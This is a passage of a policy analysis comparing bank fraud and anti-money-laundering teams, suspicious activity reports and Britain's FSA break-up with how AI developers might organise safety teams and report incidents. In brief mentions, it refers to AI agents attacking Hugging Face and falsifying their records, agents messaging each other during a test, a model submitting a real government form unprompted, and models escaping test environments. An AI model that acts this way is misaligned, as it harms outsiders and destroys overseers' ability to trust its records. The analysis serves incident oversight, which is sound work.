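JPMorgan filed no report in the United States until after Madoff's arrest. The London AML head telephoned the head of AML in New York, failed to get through and did not try anyone else there. The bank had no formal procedure for sharing suspicions between regions. A senior US compliance officer at the investment bank received the memo and discussed it with colleagues in a hallway. They found press articles from 2001 that raised similar doubts, and the officer took these to mean that regulators had probably already looked into the matter. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2014) adds that US legal and compliance employees learned of the London report in November but never told the AML staff who would have decided whether to file a report in the United States.

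This is a weaker argument for FRAML than it first appears, because the person who reported Madoff in London was already an AML officer. The bank failed to pass information between London and New York, and between its businesses and its AML staff. Putting the New York fraud and AML teams under one head would not have got the memo to either team. A worldwide case file might have done so, as would a rule that a report in one country starts a review in every other country where the customer has accounts.

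The case does support a broader argument for sharing information. The traders and risk officers were doing something close to fraud work when they asked whether Madoff might cheat the bank, and they protected its money well. On the day of the arrest, the chief risk officer wrote to senior colleagues that "we actually look like we have some clue of what we're doing". Preet Bharara, the US attorney, was more critical, saying that JPMorgan "knew how to connect the dots" when its own money was at risk, according to PBS's *JPMorgan to pay over 2 billion for Madoff Ponzi scheme*.

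Even a US report filed on time might have come too late to save most of the money. Madoff's accounts held about $3 billion on the day of the London report, and about $2.45 billion of that left in the next five business days. If the 30-day period began with the memo of 16 October, a SAR was due by 15 November. To keep the money in the accounts, somebody would have had to call the authorities or block payments within days, as a fraud team does. Prosecutors quoted by Courthouse News said the $1.7 billion forfeiture represented part of the money that left between the London report and the arrest.

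### TD Bank's different fault

TD Bank reached plea agreements with US prosecutors in October 2024. It admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* that three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

The main fault was underspending. TD's managers followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets should not rise from year to year. The bank's software monitored only about 8% of transaction volume, and about $18.3 trillion went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less on anti-money-laundering (AML) work than its peers. In 2018 the AML team had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts.

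FinCEN also criticised TD's "siloed governance structure". Unlike JPMorgan's silos, TD's were inside the AML function. The head of AML technology, who oversaw the monitoring software, reported primarily to the global head of AML at the Canadian parent and only secondarily to the US officer responsible for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the US Department of Justice, that officer believed that technology issues were not part of the job.

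TD had created this arrangement partly by merging its AML technology and operations groups across Canada and the United States. The American officer was still legally responsible for the work in the United States but did not control the shared groups that did it. The failure at JPMorgan was different, because there officers in two countries had not passed on a suspicion.

Information also got lost between TD's branches and its AML investigators. Branch staff reported people who were depositing large amounts of cash for Da Ying Sze, a money launderer who bribed employees with gift cards. An AML manager told them they did not need to report the same people again for six months because an investigation was already under way. After instructions like this, some branch employees assumed the activity was acceptable. A case file that branch staff could add to might have prevented this misunderstanding,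 though it might not have helped with employees who were taking Sze's gift cards.

FinCEN describes no split between TD's fraud and AML teams, so the case cannot show whether FRAML would have helped. It might not have, because a merged team that TD judged by its losses would have had little reason to pursue customers who were making the bank money. TD's sales staff wrote of one group of suspicious customers that "the cash is what is making this [relationship] so lucrative".

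The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, chose a remedy that fits this diagnosis. Its *Consent Order* (2024) stops TD's US banks from growing until they comply. The order also requires an anti-money-laundering officer with enough independence, authority and resources to do the job, and enough staff with authority of their own. TD neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

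### Counterparts in AI companies

The security team at an AI developer resembles a bank's fraud team because it protects the company's own property, such as model weights, and has to act while the intruder still has access. A developer would want such a team even if no law required one.

The abuse team, which handles misuse, is closer to a bank's anti-money-laundering (AML) team. The victims are usually outside the company, and the offender may be a paying customer. The team may also have to decide whether to tell the police without warning the user. The match is only partial, because an abuse team can also block a request or close an account immediately, as fraud staff do.

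Safety failures can also harm mainly outsiders, as Hugging Face found. A safety team therefore has the same weakness as an AML team, in that its work may save the company little money in the short run. The safety team also needs some independence from colleagues who want to continue a test or release a model. If one executive ran all three teams and the company judged that executive by its own losses, stolen weights would probably get more attention than misuse or safety. TD's experience also suggests that the person who answers to a regulator for safety should have authority over the monitoring software, even if the security team runs it.

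At an AI developer, on-call staff and safety researchers also work at different speeds. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run continue in June, nobody yet understood why its agents were messaging each other. A fraud team would often hold a suspicious payment first and investigate afterwards. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, with on-call staff pausing the test and safety researchers then taking as long as they need to find the cause.

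AI developers may find it harder to share data between teams than banks do. A bank's fraud and anti-money-laundering staff can both file information under a customer's name. Security and abuse teams can often do the same with a user's account, since stolen and abusive accounts leave similar traces. But a model in an internal test has no customer, so the safety team would have to file its case under the model or the test run, and a colleague searching for a suspicious account might never find it. Security and abuse teams are therefore the more natural pair to join first, much as McKinsey's middle model paired cybersecurity with fraud.

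The largest difference is that fraud and AML staff both look for people who are trying to deceive the bank, so they can share watch lists, training and knowledge of criminals' methods. Security and abuse teams have opponents of this kind, but a safety team often does not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were one exception, because they falsified some of their records and investigators could not simply trust what they had written. The visa-form case, by contrast, had no intruder to trace and no abusive user to ban. An investigator trained to look for a culprit might have closed the case without asking why the model had gone to the real website.

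## Suspicious activity reports: the cost and yield of one duty for many crimes

US regulators merged the reporting of fraud and money laundering several years before banks began trying to merge the teams that investigate these crimes. Since April 1996, US banks have reported almost any suspected crime on one form, the SAR, sent to one office, FinCEN. Before that, each federal banking regulator had its own form for referring crimes, and banks sent copies to several agencies. The SAR is therefore a thirty-year trial of a merged form and filing channel. Police search the reports constantly, but FinCEN now receives millions of them a year, and large banks admit that some have little value.

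### How a report works

The $5,000 reporting duty applies if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of three things, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*:

- The transaction involves money laundering or other illegal activity.
- Somebody designed it to evade the Bank Secrecy Act.
- It has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank has looked at the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

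"Reason to suspect" is the demanding part, because a bank can break the law by missing something it should have noticed.

In the example of the retired teacher whose $9,000 passed through a student's mule account, the bank would name the student as the subject. It would tick the boxes for both fraud and money laundering and describe in its own words what happened. If it could not identify a suspect, it would have 60 days to file instead of the usual 30. If the crime were continuing and needed immediate attention, the bank would also have to telephone the police.

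Breaking the secrecy of a SAR is an offence, but staff may talk to the student about the teacher's money. In September 2026, FinCEN and other regulators confirmed that banks can discuss suspected fraud with the subject of a report if they do not reveal that the report exists, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. The law also protects the bank from civil lawsuits over what it reports, so the student cannot win damages by proving the suspicion was wrong.

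A bank that fails to report has no such protection. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, most of it on TD Bank. Filing an unnecessary report takes some staff time, but failing to file a required one can contribute to a very large fine.

FinCEN stores the reports in a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. The report on the student might lead a detective to open a case. More often, a detective already suspects the student because of another victim, searches for the student's name and finds the report.

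Neither use is quick enough to get the teacher's money back. Although one form covers nearly every crime, urgent cases needed a separate channel, FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. Through it, FinCEN asks foreign counterparts to stop payments that went abroad. Victims and their banks referred $362.6 million to the program in fiscal 2025. Foreign partners froze about half, and $95.5 million went back to victims that year.

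### Millions of reports

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Filers marked 1.8 million of them (about 38%) for fraud, 2 million for money laundering and 1.25 million for structuring. Structuring means splitting cash into smaller amounts to avoid a separate report that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. A single SAR can carry several labels, so the figures overlap.

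The form also covers computer crime. Filers marked 74,000 reports as cyber events. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts more than 8,500 reports of cyber crimes against financial institutions themselves and almost 31,000 of cyber crimes against their customers. A bank can therefore use the same form when an attacker breaks into its systems and when a customer abuses its services. (The accounting firm puts the total for the calendar year at 4.1 million, well below FinCEN's fiscal-year figure. The different periods alone are unlikely to explain the gap.)

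FinCEN had too few staff to study every report. Kellerman calculated in *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma* that if half of its roughly 300 staff did nothing but read SARs, each would have to analyse at least 118 every working day to cover an annual total of 4.6 million. Between 2014 and 2022, the number of reports rose by 124% and the number of staff by 3%.

Switzerland receives far fewer reports than the United States, about one-sixth as many relative to population, but the number is growing faster. Its money-laundering reporting office, MROS, received 21,087 in 2025, up 39.3% in a year and nearly four times the 2020 total, according to Maher's *MROS Annual Report 2025*, a compliance software company's summary of the official report. Fraud appeared in 64.3% of the reports. MROS referred 1,375 cases to prosecutors, often combining several reports into one case.

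The Swiss legal duty has also changed. In 2016, banks and other firms filed 62.8% of reports under a rule that allowed but did not require reporting; by 2025, they filed 76.6% under a rule that required it. We would expect this if compulsion increases reporting, but Maher also cites better monitoring software and more complicated crime, and nobody has separated the effects.

### What banks pay and police get

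*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what 11 banks spent to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. Their direct costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Reporting suspicious and other activity made up 28% of compliance costs on average, slightly less than checking customers' identities. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but the GAO worked out the costs in detail and had no incentive to overstate them.

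Newer Australian estimates show a similar pattern. AUSTRAC's *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing by the country's financial intelligence agency, puts the annual cost of anti-money-laundering rules at A$6,020 for a business with turnover below A$200,000. That is at least 3% of turnover, before the savings AUSTRAC expects from its free starter kits. For a business with turnover above A$10 million, the average cost would be A$58,600, or less than 0.6% of turnover.

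The most quoted figure on what police do with SARs comes from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks. In 2017, the institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Among those that kept records, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up from law enforcement, such as a subpoena or a request for documents. If that rate held across the group, police followed up about once for every 600 alerts.

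Banks that want lighter rules have a reason to publicise such a number. The number also leaves out a lot of use, since a detective who finds what they need in the database has no reason to contact the bank. The GAO instead surveyed six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of their investigative staff had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. That figure includes use of the routine reports on large cash transactions, so it does not measure the use of SARs alone.

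The most recent figures show the same contrast. About 39% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime in fiscal 2025 had links to SARs or cash reports. But only about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total, named subjects of the FBI's five listed programmes. The other 99.6% are not all worthless, because other agencies also use the reports and a SAR may become useful years after a bank files it. Still, SARs can help many investigations even when most of the reports are never useful to anyone.

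FinCEN also surveyed its users, and about nine in ten of the roughly 1,400 who responded said the data gave them new leads. But more than 12,000 people had access a year earlier, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) warns that those who did not respond to that year's survey may have differed from those who did. People who find the database useless are probably less likely to respond.

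### Crying wolf

Banks send many reports that nobody follows up. The economist Előd Takáts offered a formal explanation in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), arguing that high fines for missed reports can make banks report so much that the reports stop being informative. Compliance staff call such over-reporting defensive filing.

In the model, a bank monitors an account and gets a noisy signal, from which it can estimate only the probability that the customer is laundering money. The government sees whether the bank filed a report but not this probability, and it uses the reports to decide where to direct its limited effort. If the government later discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

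A simplified version of the bank's choice fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is guilty, *q* the chance that the government discovers an unreported launderer anyway, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing. The bank reports when

*p* × *q* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $100 and the government discovers 5% of unreported launderers. If the fine is $40,000, the bank minimizes its expected costs by reporting every customer it thinks is more than 5% likely to be guilty. If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the cut-off falls to 0.2%, so the bank reports even customers it thinks are 99.5% likely to be innocent.

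The effect on police can be severe. Suppose a bank's software has flagged 10,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to launderers, and the police can investigate 500. The bank's staff know enough to rank the accounts roughly by suspicion, and 80 of the 100 launderers are in the top 500.

| What the bank sends | Launderers it has reported | Launderers the police find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 500 most suspicious accounts | 80 | 80 |
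| The 2,000 most suspicious, in no order | 95 | About 24 |
| All 10,000, in no order | 100 | About 5 |

In the last row, the police have to choose 500 accounts at random. One in every hundred is guilty, so they catch about 5 launderers, down from 80. Yet nobody can fine the bank, because it has reported every launderer.

Fines that are too low give a bank little reason to monitor its customers or report them. Very high fines can also weaken monitoring, because a bank that intends to report everyone has little reason to monitor carefully and so may know less about its customers. The best fine is therefore somewhere in between.

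Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example with the $1 million fine, a fee of $2,400 would raise the total cost of a report to $2,500 and bring the cut-off back to 5%. A fee would make the bank pay for some of the police time its report uses, though it would be hard to persuade legislators to charge companies for helping the police.

Takáts found that US data were consistent with the model. Reports may also have risen for other reasons, such as growth in online fraud and the extension of the duty to more kinds of business. The model also leaves out some features of real reporting. A SAR contains a written account, so a reader can often tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. FinCEN's largest penalties, such as TD Bank's, are for weak programmes more than for single missed reports.

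Australia shows that one reporting rule can produce both too many reports and too few. AUSTRAC told ministers that it wanted fewer suspicious matter reports (its equivalent of SARs) that "contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes". Yet it also found that 98% of wealth managers had filed no reports in 2025, and that three businesses had sent nearly two-thirds of the sector's total. Lower fines would hardly help with the 98% that filed nothing. US reporting is also concentrated, with the ten largest filers sending about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024.

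### The changes of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have recently moved somewhat towards lower penalties and fewer reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. They said that a bank does not have to file merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000. Once it has reported a customer, it does not have to run a separate review to see whether the activity continues. It also does not have to document each decision not to file. The consultancy Treliant advised banks to consider whether their procedures for reporting structuring were "overly-defensive".

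In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would change what supervisors punish. FinCEN (2026) says the rule would let institutions focus their resources on higher-risk areas. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve serious action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN also concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) still described both as proposals on 26 October.

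In the model, the proposal would lower the expected fine for an isolated miss but keep it for a bank that neglects its duties. That seems better than a general cut in fines, which would also have lowered the expected fine for TD Bank's underspending. The proposal would not change the reporting requirements themselves, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out. The $5,000 trigger and the words "reason to suspect" would stay. If banks file fewer SARs after a final rule, that would be fairly good evidence that fear of punishment had been driving part of the volume.

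Other remedies try to improve the reports. Switzerland's MROS planned to start regularly measuring each institution's data quality in mid-2026 and sending it the results, compared with those of its peers. It is also developing scores to decide which reports its staff read first. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, wants banks to measure how many of their alerts turn out to be suspicious and to stop using a "drag net". *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* accepts that better monitoring may no longer detect everything that banks used to call suspicious. Banks would save money this way, but the argument is sound if police are short of time.

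### The value of a searchable heap

The best objection to the crying-wolf argument is that police no longer need to read most reports. Kellerman argues that agencies are turning SARs from tips into a database, in which case volume may be a small problem or none. A weak report on the student is useless as a lead but becomes useful when a second bank reports the same person or a detective searches for the name. Software can also do some of the ranking that the bank failed to do. If it could rank the 10,000 accounts as well as the bank's staff could, the police would again find 80 launderers.

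Agencies made 63.9 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act data in fiscal 2025. About 96% of these came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, so many were probably automatic checks. Figures from the tax service's criminal investigators are better evidence of how the data are used. About one in ten of the investigations they opened that year began with a SAR, but in 88.6% the main subject had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing, so investigators evidently come across the reports far more often than they start from them. FinCEN also studies reports in bulk. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 5,702 reports on suspected health care fraud, involving about $17.5 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases financial trend analysis on health care fraud* (2026).

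Agencies have begun to tell banks how to write reports that software can process. In its updated guide, AUSTRAC asked institutions to stop writing in capital letters, partly because capitals make it harder for its software to recognise names and match keywords.

The 88.6% figure may overstate how much the reports help. Banks file more than 21 million cash reports a year, many of them on people who run ordinary cash businesses, so finding a report on a suspect does not prove that it helped the case. A large database also harms privacy, since it holds suspicions about many innocent people who can't find out that they are in it.

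Dutch firms must report transactions that meet certain objective criteria, even if nothing about them seems suspicious. In 2019 the Netherlands added a criterion linked to high-risk countries. It produced 1,921,737 reports in a year, and the Dutch agency found that 686 of them, about one in 2,800, related to suspicious activity. The agency adjusted the criterion, and the total fell sharply the next year. The excess reports came from a badly chosen criterion, which the agency could fix without changing fines or reorganising offices.

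Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets police search financial data without first collecting all of it. They can ask FinCEN to send the names of people suspected of terrorism or money laundering to thousands of institutions, which check their own records. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches. This works only after police have a suspect, so it cannot replace the leads that identify one. But it weakens the case for filing millions of doubtful reports just so police can search them later.

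### One form for AI incidents

A common form for AI incidents would save developers from describing the same event several times, but it would barely reduce the number of reports. Suppose the law requires developers to report 200 safety events, 300 security events and 9,500 cases of misuse in a year, and 100 of these events currently need two reports. One form would cut 10,000 filings to 9,900. To cut them further, lawmakers would have to change what developers must report or the penalties for failing to report it.

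Officials could also miss the rarest reports if all kinds were merged. If they had time for 500 of the 9,900 and picked them at random, they would see about ten of the 200 safety events. With a separate safety form, they could read all 200. The simplest solution is a common form with a box for each kind of risk, as the SAR has for each kind of crime, and specialist staff who read each kind separately. Developers will sometimes tick the wrong box, so the staff would need a way to pass reports to one another.

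Penalties are harder to share across different kinds of report. A SAR is almost always about somebody else's crime, so the bank has little to lose by over-reporting. A developer's report of misuse is similar, because it is about a user. But a report that a model escaped its test environment describes the developer's own failure and may help a prosecutor or a competitor. Developers are therefore likely to over-report misuse and under-report safety failures. Imposing the same large fine for every missed report might lead developers to disclose more safety failures, but also to make many more accusations against users.

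The same problem affects GovAI's recommendation to make near misses reportable. If a developer could be fined heavily for leaving out any near miss, it might report every blocked connection in its logs, and officials would struggle to find the one that mattered. A better arrangement might punish developers for hiding serious incidents or failing to monitor properly, but be lenient about honest misjudgements of near misses. Takáts's reporting fee would work poorly here because it would discourage the candid reports that regulators find hardest to get.

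Lawmakers could also require developers to preserve detailed logs and search them when officials ask, much as banks do under section 314(a). If officials learned that a model had submitted a government form without being told to, they could ask every developer to look for similar submissions by its models. Routine data would stay with the companies, and there could be few enough incident reports for officials to read.

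## Britain's single financial regulator and its break-up

American banks report suspected crimes to a single office but answer to several supervisors. In 1997 Britain decided to merge its financial supervisors into one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA oversaw most of the financial industry until 2013, when the government replaced it with two bodies after a banking crisis that the FSA had failed to foresee. There is good evidence that the FSA neglected one of its two main tasks, although the merger was probably not the main reason British banks failed.

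### Siloed, integrated and twin-peaks supervision

Financial supervisors have two main jobs. Prudential supervision means checking that a firm is sound, for example that a bank isn't lending recklessly. Soundness depends largely on a firm's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and its liquidity (cash, or assets it can sell quickly). Conduct supervision means checking how a firm treats its customers, for example whether a bank sells them unsuitable pensions.

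Governments usually divide this work in one of three ways:

- Siloed supervision gives banks, insurers and securities firms a separate authority each.
- Integrated supervision puts all of these firms under one authority. The FSA did both jobs for all of them.
- Twin-peaks supervision has two authorities, one for the soundness of firms and one for their conduct.

Michael Taylor proposed twin peaks in 1995, two years before Britain chose a single authority, according to *Scaling the Twin Peaks* (Conlon and Huan, 2019). Labels for these regulatory structures vary. Llewellyn (2006), in *Institutional Structure of Financial Regulation and Supervision*, calls an authority like the FSA "unified" and uses "integrated" for any single prudential supervisor, even if another body handles conduct. Some research on integration uses "integrated" in Llewellyn's sense and so counts twin-peaks countries as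 integrated.

### Why Britain merged its supervisors

On 20 May 1997, less than three weeks after a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced the merger in Parliament. Brown argued that banks, insurers and securities firms were becoming hard to tell apart, and that financial groups managed their business as a whole while each supervisor looked at only one part. According to Hansard (1997), the official record of debates, he complained that a bank could have five regulators and that compliance departments were almost bigger than marketing departments. In his view, a single regulator would be cheaper for firms and would oversee the whole group.

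Kenneth Clarke, Chancellor until the election, objected that "separate people with separate skills" had previously regulated banking, insurance and other financial services. The Governor of the Bank of England, which was about to lose the supervision of banks, was less concerned. He argued in the Bank's *Reforms to the UK monetary policy framework and financial services regulation* (1997) that success depends on how people manage regulation within a structure, not on the structure itself.

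The FSA took over the work of eight agencies, according to *Integrated Financial Supervision and its Implications for Banking Sector Stability* (Hussain, 2009). Parliament gave it four objectives: market confidence, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and fighting financial crime. Parliament added financial stability as a separate objective only in 2010. The FSA shared the work of preventing a banking crisis with the Bank of England, which remained responsible for the stability of the system as a whole, and the Treasury, under what officials called the Tripartite arrangements.

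### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. In August 2007 these markets seized up, and in September the bank's customers queued to withdraw their savings. It was the first run on the retail deposits of a British bank since Victorian times, according to the *Fifth Report*, which MPs on the Treasury Committee published in January 2008. The MPs held the bank's directors mainly responsible but found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

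The FSA published a summary of its internal review that March. The review found that supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers about the weakness of their business model, that senior staff had not checked the supervisors' work, and that the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank and had not properly used the information it held. It also found that the supervision of Northern Rock was an extreme case and did not reflect how the FSA usually supervised large firms. The FSA's board added that better supervision might not have changed the outcome.

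The FSA held only eight of its scheduled supervisory meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, and it moved responsibility for the bank between three departments. Most of this was poor execution, and a prudential regulator with no other duties could have made the same mistakes.

The MPs did not recommend breaking up the FSA. They wanted a single authority to handle failing banks, but thought it should be outside the FSA because the system needed "creative tension".

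### The Royal Bank of Scotland, 2008

The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was much larger. RBS led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in October 2007, after inspecting only two ring binders and a CD of ABN AMRO's private records. A year later RBS could no longer borrow enough to keep going, and the government put in £45.5 billion of capital to save it.

The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found that the supervisors of RBS, unlike those of Northern Rock, had largely done what their managers expected of them. The fault was in the approach chosen by the FSA's leaders, who had given liquidity a low priority and relied on banks' managers to control risk. They also offered well-behaved banks a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision, which RBS received in 2006 and 2007.

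The team supervising RBS had only seven people in early 2005 and the equivalent of four and a half full-time staff in October 2007, as the takeover was being completed. One person at a time covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays.

The FSA put much of its limited effort into conduct. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme required firms to document how they looked after customers at every stage of a sale, with deadlines in March and December 2008. Supervisors had to read the documents and visit the firms. The FSA concluded that this took up a lot of its RBS supervision team's time while the risks to the bank were growing rapidly.

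The same pattern appears in the FSA board's minutes from January 2006 to July 2007. Of the 61 major topics the board discussed, one concerned the soundness of banks. The managing director responsible for the big banking groups reported 229 items to the board, five of which concerned bank soundness. Two of those five were about the rival bids for ABN AMRO by RBS and Barclays, but they dealt with which country's regulator would be in charge, not whether the takeover was dangerous.

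The board had understandable reasons for this. Many customers had just lost money in scandals over pensions, mortgages and the insurer Equitable Life. No large British bank had failed in recent memory, and nearly everyone in authority believed modern finance had made banks safer.

### The break-up

In 2009 the FSA's board considered creating two sub-boards if the authority survived, one for soundness and one for conduct. It decided not to make such a large change before the coming general election. In June 2010 the new government chose to break up the FSA instead, so Britain never tried this milder option.

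The split took effect on 1 April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of all financial firms. It also checks the soundness of the thousands of firms outside the PRA's remit, so most British financial firms still have a single supervisor for both. A new committee at the Bank of England watches for risks to the whole financial system, which neither the Bank nor the FSA had clearly been responsible for.

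### Whether integration caused the failure

The FSA's chairman wrote in the foreword to the RBS report that combining the two jobs "created the danger that attention would switch away from prudential issues" in calm periods. The report appeared 18 months after the government had decided on the split, and blaming the structure was convenient for an organisation whose leaders had made the decisions. But the counts from the board's minutes are harder to dismiss because the board recorded its agendas before anyone knew what would happen.

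The minutes show that the board neglected bank soundness, but they don't show that a separate prudential board would have done better. Its members would probably have shared the common belief that banks were safe. They would also have applied the same international capital rules, which were far too weak. The FSA later estimated that RBS's best-quality capital was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007, compared with the 9.5% that later rules would have required.

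A separate board would also have faced the same political pressure. In 2005 Gordon Brown promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation. That year the FSA's chairman reassured Prime Minister Tony Blair that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, and that American regulators assigned far more staff to comparable banks.

The United States had those extra staff and a siloed system, but its banks also failed. Hussain counts five federal regulators for banks and securities firms, while each state supervised its own insurers. In September 2008 Washington Mutual, overseen by a specialist supervisor of savings banks, became the largest bank failure in American history. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank overseen by the securities regulator, went bankrupt the same month. The Netherlands already had twin peaks, but within a few weeks of the British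 and American failures it had to nationalise the Dutch business of the bank Fortis and inject €10 billion into ING.

The FSA also repaired much of its prudential work before the split. Its board focused on the crisis from the summer of 2007, and by June 2011 it had 23 people supervising RBS. An integrated authority could evidently do this work once its leaders thought it mattered. But the FSA's leaders came to think so only after the crisis had started, and attention might drift again after a few quiet years.

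### Why visible work crowds out invisible work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of drift in a 1991 paper on workers with more than one task. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The employer cannot see the effort and sees only a noisy result for each task, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It pays

wage = fixed sum + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂,

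where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rewards for better results. If an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, the worker will put extra hours into the task with the larger reward. The employer might want to reward both equally. But if the second result depends mostly on luck, a large *a*₂ makes the worker's pay a lottery, and the employer has to pay more to persuade anyone to accept it. So *a*₂ stays low, and a strong reward for the first task pulls effort away from the second.

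Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for the visible task, in some cases by paying a flat wage. They also concluded that the employer can give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Twin peaks resembles this second remedy.

The rewards for a regulator's leaders are praise, larger budgets and fewer hostile questions in Parliament, rather than a bonus for each mis-sold pension they prevent. These rewards depend on results that other people can see.

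Suppose an authority has 100 inspectors. Some look for mis-selling, and the number of complaints shows their results every quarter. The others check whether banks are sound. If too few inspectors do this, a large bank fails about once a decade, at a cost of £10 billion.

| Inspectors on mis-selling | Inspectors on soundness | Customers' yearly losses | Yearly chance of a bank failure | Average yearly cost of failures | Average total |
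| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | £400 million | 5% | £500 million | £900 million |
| 90 | 10 | £250 million | 10% | £1 billion | £1.25 billion |

Moving 40 inspectors to mis-selling makes the public worse off by £350 million a year on average. But in any year without a bank failure, people see only that customers' losses have fallen by £150 million. A chief executive who makes the move and serves for five years has a 59% chance of leaving before any bank fails, and will probably leave with a good reputation. If a bank does fail, it is hard to prove that the move was to blame, because the even split also carries a 23% chance of a failure in five years.

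If the government puts 50 inspectors in each of two authorities, neither chief can take inspectors from the other. This prevents the diversion, but it doesn't make the work on soundness easier to judge. The prudential authority could still become complacent, and ministers could still cut its budget after ten years without a crisis. A single authority could get much of the same protection by fixing the number of inspectors for each task, though it would lose some flexibility in an emergency.

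The FSA differed from this example in having another distraction besides Treating Customers Fairly. Many of its prudential specialists spent 2006 and 2007 checking banks' mathematical models for a new set of capital rules. This work concerned banks' soundness and had deadlines and output that was easy to count, but it did nothing to make RBS safer. A purely prudential authority can therefore also drift towards the work that is easy to count, at the expense of the rest.

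### Agencies with competing mandates

Christopher Carrigan, a professor of public policy, studied the problem more widely in *Structured to Fail?*, using statistics, a formal model and a long case study of the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The agency had multiple and sometimes conflicting duties. So did Japan's nuclear safety agency, which had to promote nuclear power as well as oversee it, according to a Cato Institute review of the book. Carrigan concludes that combining competing duties is sometimes better than separating them, which is what critics usually call for after disasters like the oil spill.

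Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US federal agencies with more programmes performed worse. The main reason seems to be that they more often have to take conflicting stances towards the same people, such as helping a company through one programme and policing it through another.

Two things limit how far this applies to the FSA. First, legislators do not assign programmes at random, and an agency with many of them may simply have a harder job. Second, the book is about agencies that combine regulation with something else, such as promoting an industry. Both of the FSA's main jobs were regulatory, so its stances towards a bank conflicted less. A failing bank harms its customers too. The FSA's difficulty was mainly in dividing its attention, which is closer to Holmström and Milgrom's model.

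### Evidence from many countries

*Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, a 2006 paper by the International Monetary Fund economists Čihák and Podpiera, tested whether integration helps by comparing how well supervisors in different countries complied with international standards. Integrated supervisors scored higher and treated different kinds of firm more consistently. But much of the gap disappeared once the paper adjusted for other differences, mainly that countries with integrated supervisors tended to be richer. It also found no significant reduction in staff, which weakens one of the usual arguments for a merger.

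They later extended the comparison to 84 countries. Integration was again associated with more consistent supervision, and with better supervision of insurers and securities firms. They also found some support for twin peaks, which is compatible with their support for integration because they counted Australia and the Netherlands, which had twin peaks, as integrated. The finding therefore supports having one prudential supervisor for all kinds of firm, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the same body should also supervise conduct.

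Compliance with standards is also a doubtful measure of whether a supervisor will prevent a disaster. The National Audit Office, which audits public bodies in Britain, reviewed the FSA in April 2007, five months before the run on Northern Rock. The review was so favourable that a Treasury minister called the FSA a world leader in a number of areas.

Hussain studied bank stability directly in an undergraduate honours thesis at New York University. Countries with a single supervisor had fewer banking crises, but they were also richer and had more developed banks. In regressions, which are statistical comparisons that allow for some of these differences, having a single supervisor made no difference to bank performance. On a finer measure, more integrated supervision was associated with slightly fewer bad loans. A student thesis deserves less weight than published research, but the result fits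 Čihák and Podpiera's finding that successful countries often choose integrated supervisors, which makes integration look better than it is.

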